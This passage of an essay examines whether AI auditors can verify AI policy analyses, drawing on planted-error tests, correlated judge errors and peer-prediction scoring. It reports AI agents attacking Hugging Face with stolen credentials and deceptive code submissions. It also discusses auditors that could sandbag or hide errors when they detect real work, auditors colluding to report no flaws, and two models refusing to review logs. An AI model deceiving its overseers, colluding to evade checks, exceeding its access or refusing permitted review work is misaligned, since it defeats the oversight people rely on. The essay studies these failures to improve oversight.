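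The legislature could also start the allowance a year early in randomly chosen regions and ask the AIs for sealed forecasts of the difference in employment between those regions and the rest. This would test the actual policy before it took effect nationwide, but it would show only the first year's effect. Parents in the other regions might also already be changing their plans because they knew the money was coming.

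## Whether another AI can do the checking for the human

A citizen who can't follow the case for the child allowance could ask a second AI to audit it, much as shareholders rely on an accountant instead of reading the ledgers. The auditor would check the thousands of pages and list any mistakes. If the citizen could trust the auditor, they would only have to read the list.

But the list also comes from an AI, and the citizen can't check it either. A third AI could audit the second, and a fourth could audit the third, but the citizen would still have to trust the last one. To end this regress, someone has to compare an auditor's report with something people already know.

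The usual solution is to test the auditor on planted errors. Planting an error is much easier than finding one. A clerk in the budget office who changes one figure in a million-line calculation knows where the error is, though the same clerk could never have found it. If the auditor finds 95 of 100 such errors, the office has evidence of the auditor's skill without knowing how the auditor works.

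### Testing auditors on planted errors

Paul Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026). The best, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst caught 30. An auditor that catches 71% of errors would miss a single fatal one almost three times in ten. If an analysis contained five errors, the auditor would have about an 18% chance of catching them all. Newer models would probably do better.

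Litvak's first set of errors was too easy, so the later ones included deletions as well as changes. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the possibility that some had been left out. This is a serious weakness for auditing policy, because leaving out a study with contrary findings is an easy way to mislead a legislature.

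Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and except for those that matched planted errors, nobody has checked how many were right.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Staff can plant only errors they can think of, and the worst errors in a superhuman analysis may be ones they can't. Another AI could plant harder ones. *FLAWS* (2025), a test built from scientific papers, uses two models to plant errors so that it doesn't rely on the same model to plant and find them. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's remained after filters removed the invalid and easy ones. If the office used an AI to plant errors, it would have to trust that AI, but it could compare each altered passage with the original, which is much easier than auditing the whole analysis.

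A high score shows that an auditor can find errors, but the auditor may not report all the errors it finds. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) assumes that a capable AI can imitate a less capable one but not the reverse. If an auditor wanted the allowance to pass and could tell tests from real work, it could do well on every test and then leave a real error unreported. The office could make this harder by planting a few errors in every real analysis before sending it out.

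### When auditors miss the same errors

An agency could also use several auditors. If three auditors each miss 10% of flaws and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of flaws. If they learned from the same data and miss the same flaws, the three together will miss 10%, no better than one.

In tests, today's models fall between these two cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

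In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By a standard formula, *n* judges with error correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so these three were equivalent to about 1.4.

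With that correlation, two auditors that each miss 10% of flaws would both miss about 6% of them. With a third such auditor, all three would miss between 2% and 6%, depending on how their misses overlap. Even 2% is twenty times the 0.1% that the agency would expect from three independent auditors.

Larger panels don't help much either. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Some of these errors may only reflect ambiguous sentences, since the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

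Litvak's results are more encouraging, because the eleven systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best one caught only 71. Independent systems with the same scores would almost certainly have caught all 100, but the gain is still large. The main difference from Kohli's panel is that Litvak counted an error as caught if any one system found it, whereas a majority vote discards an objection that only one auditor raises. An agency should therefore investigate its auditors' objections instead of letting the auditors vote. Someone will then have to sort through every auditor's false alarms as well.

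### Reading more than people can

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. They couldn't read all that in six days, so they had AI agents read it, using about $400,000 worth of model time.

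METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls these AI analysts "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, the AI analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

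The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators tried to check the analysts' work by hand, but the analysts had written well over a thousand pages, and the excerpts were hard to understand out of context. The investigators found no case of an analyst lying but weren't confident they would have noticed one. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but there wasn't time to read that much.

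Hall and Thompson (2026) addressed METR's doubts in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* by having AI auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, search logs of AI agents' work that people had already labelled. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent logs, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of sandbagging (hiding one's abilities). Catching more would have meant more false alarms. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs.

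Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. Suppose 100 of 10,000 policy analyses are deliberately misleading, and an auditor catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 80 misleading analyses and 495 honest ones, so only about one in seven flagged analyses is misleading. An agency that knows both rates can still estimate how many analyses are misleading. If every analysis were honest, it would expect 500 flags, and each misleading analysis adds 0.75 on average, so it can infer from 575 flags that about 100 are misleading. But if the real false alarm rate were 6% and the agency still assumed 5%, there would be 674 flags and it would estimate 232 misleading analyses.

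A legislature about to vote on the allowance needs to judge one analysis. In this example, a clean audit lowers the chance that the analysis is misleading from 1% to about 0.2%. However, people labelled the logs in the experiment, so these rates apply to misbehaviour that people can recognise.

### Asking about one rule or fifty-seven

An auditor's verdict also depends on how many questions it gets at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) showed six models 500 exchanges between users and an AI and asked whether the AI had broken any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's rules for its models. In one exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice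 when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given all 57 rules.

The researchers compared each model's verdict on a whole list of rules with its verdicts on the same rules one at a time. With two rules, the two methods disagreed in roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges, and with 57 rules they disagreed in 40% to 80%. Part of this increase could arise because more checks give more chances for a false alarm. If a model wrongly finds a violation in 2% of single-rule checks, 57 checks will produce at least one false alarm about 68% of the time. But the models also judged most individual rules differently when they saw the full list, almost always more leniently.

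Making the models give a verdict on every rule reduced the disagreement for three models and increased it for two. Training a model to be consistent and rewriting the rules to clarify how they interact both helped more reliably. A budget office with 57 standards for a sound analysis could ask about each one separately at little extra cost, but it would first need to measure how often this produces false alarms.

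### Rewarding auditors for honesty

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules and rewards for people who know things the designer doesn't. Bergemann and colleagues apply it to AIs whose goals and abilities are unknown. One of their methods scores each AI's report against another's. It resembles the comparative tests of forecasters, but nobody has to wait for an outcome.

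Their simplest example, translated into audits, has two auditors. Half of all analyses are sound, and neither auditor finds a flaw in those. In each flawed analysis, exactly one auditor finds the flaw, and it is equally likely to be either. The legislature accepts an analysis only if neither auditor reports a flaw.

An auditor that found nothing should put the chance that the other also found nothing at two in three, while one that found a flaw can be certain that the other found none. The scoring rule treats each report as a forecast of the other auditor's report and scores it much like a Brier score, except that higher is better.

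| Auditor's report | Score if the other reports no flaw | Score if the other reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Flaw | 1 | −1 |

If the other auditor is honest, an auditor that found no flaw has an expected reward of 0.56 for saying so and 0.33 for inventing one. An auditor that found a flaw has an expected reward of 1 for reporting it and 0.78 for hiding it. Honesty therefore has the higher expected reward in both cases. Bergemann and colleagues prove that large enough rewards of this kind can make honesty the best choice even for an AI whose goal is for the analysis to pass. Rewards in training are only numbers, so the designer can make them large without spending money. But the method requires that AIs with different information have different expectations about each other, and that the designer know those expectations.

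The auditors can defeat this scheme by coordinating. If both always report no flaw, each scores 0.78 every time, compared with an average of 0.67 for reporting honestly, and the legislature accepts every flawed analysis. Either auditor could score 1 by breaking the agreement, so rivals might not keep to it, though two copies of the same model might.

Other scoring rules remove this reward. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes a rule that scores agents across many tasks by how much better their reports match on the same task than on different tasks. Agents that make no effort earn nothing on average. Two auditors that never report a flaw also gain nothing, because their reports match equally well whether or not the tasks are the same. Auditors could still score well by basing their reports on something irrelevant that both can see, such as reporting a flaw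 in every analysis longer than 1,000 pages.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer scoring on language models. A small model predicts one AI's answer, then predicts it again after seeing a second AI's answer. The more the second AI's answer improves the prediction, the higher that AI scores. The researchers used these scores to retrain a model that earlier training had made deceptive, and it recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even though the predicting model was about sixty times smaller. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing when evaluating deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

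Peer scoring rewards an AI for reporting what it believes, which may be wrong. Two honest auditors with the same blind spot would miss the same flaw, report none, and score well. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest scores if all the AIs start with the same beliefs, and nearly an equilibrium if their starting beliefs differ but they come from a large and varied population. The errors of leading models are strongly correlated, so an agency might struggle to assemble a group varied enough to expose a shared mistake.

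### Human checking as the scarce input

When AI does the auditing, people still have to spend time confirming planted errors, labelling logs and following up objections. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this time to become the scarce input. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making tasks cheaper to automate, while the cost of verifying the work rises because results take a long time to arrive and experts are scarce. Organisations then have a strong incentive to use the work unchecked, which lets hidden risks build up.

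Litvak's test shows how much more work it already takes to check an AI's comments than to produce them. GPT-5.5 reviewed a paper for about 30 cents and made roughly 51 comments. If a staff member needed 20 minutes to check each comment, checking them all would take 17 hours. But checking need not take more work for every task, because an AI critic can also save people time, as in Leike's example of the software bug.

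Fewer people may also be able to do the checking. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, reports that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%. Catalini calls the result a "missing junior loop", because people learn to verify work by doing it themselves first. A budget office that gave its routine estimates to AI would save money at once, but in ten years it might have few staff who could recognise a bad estimate.
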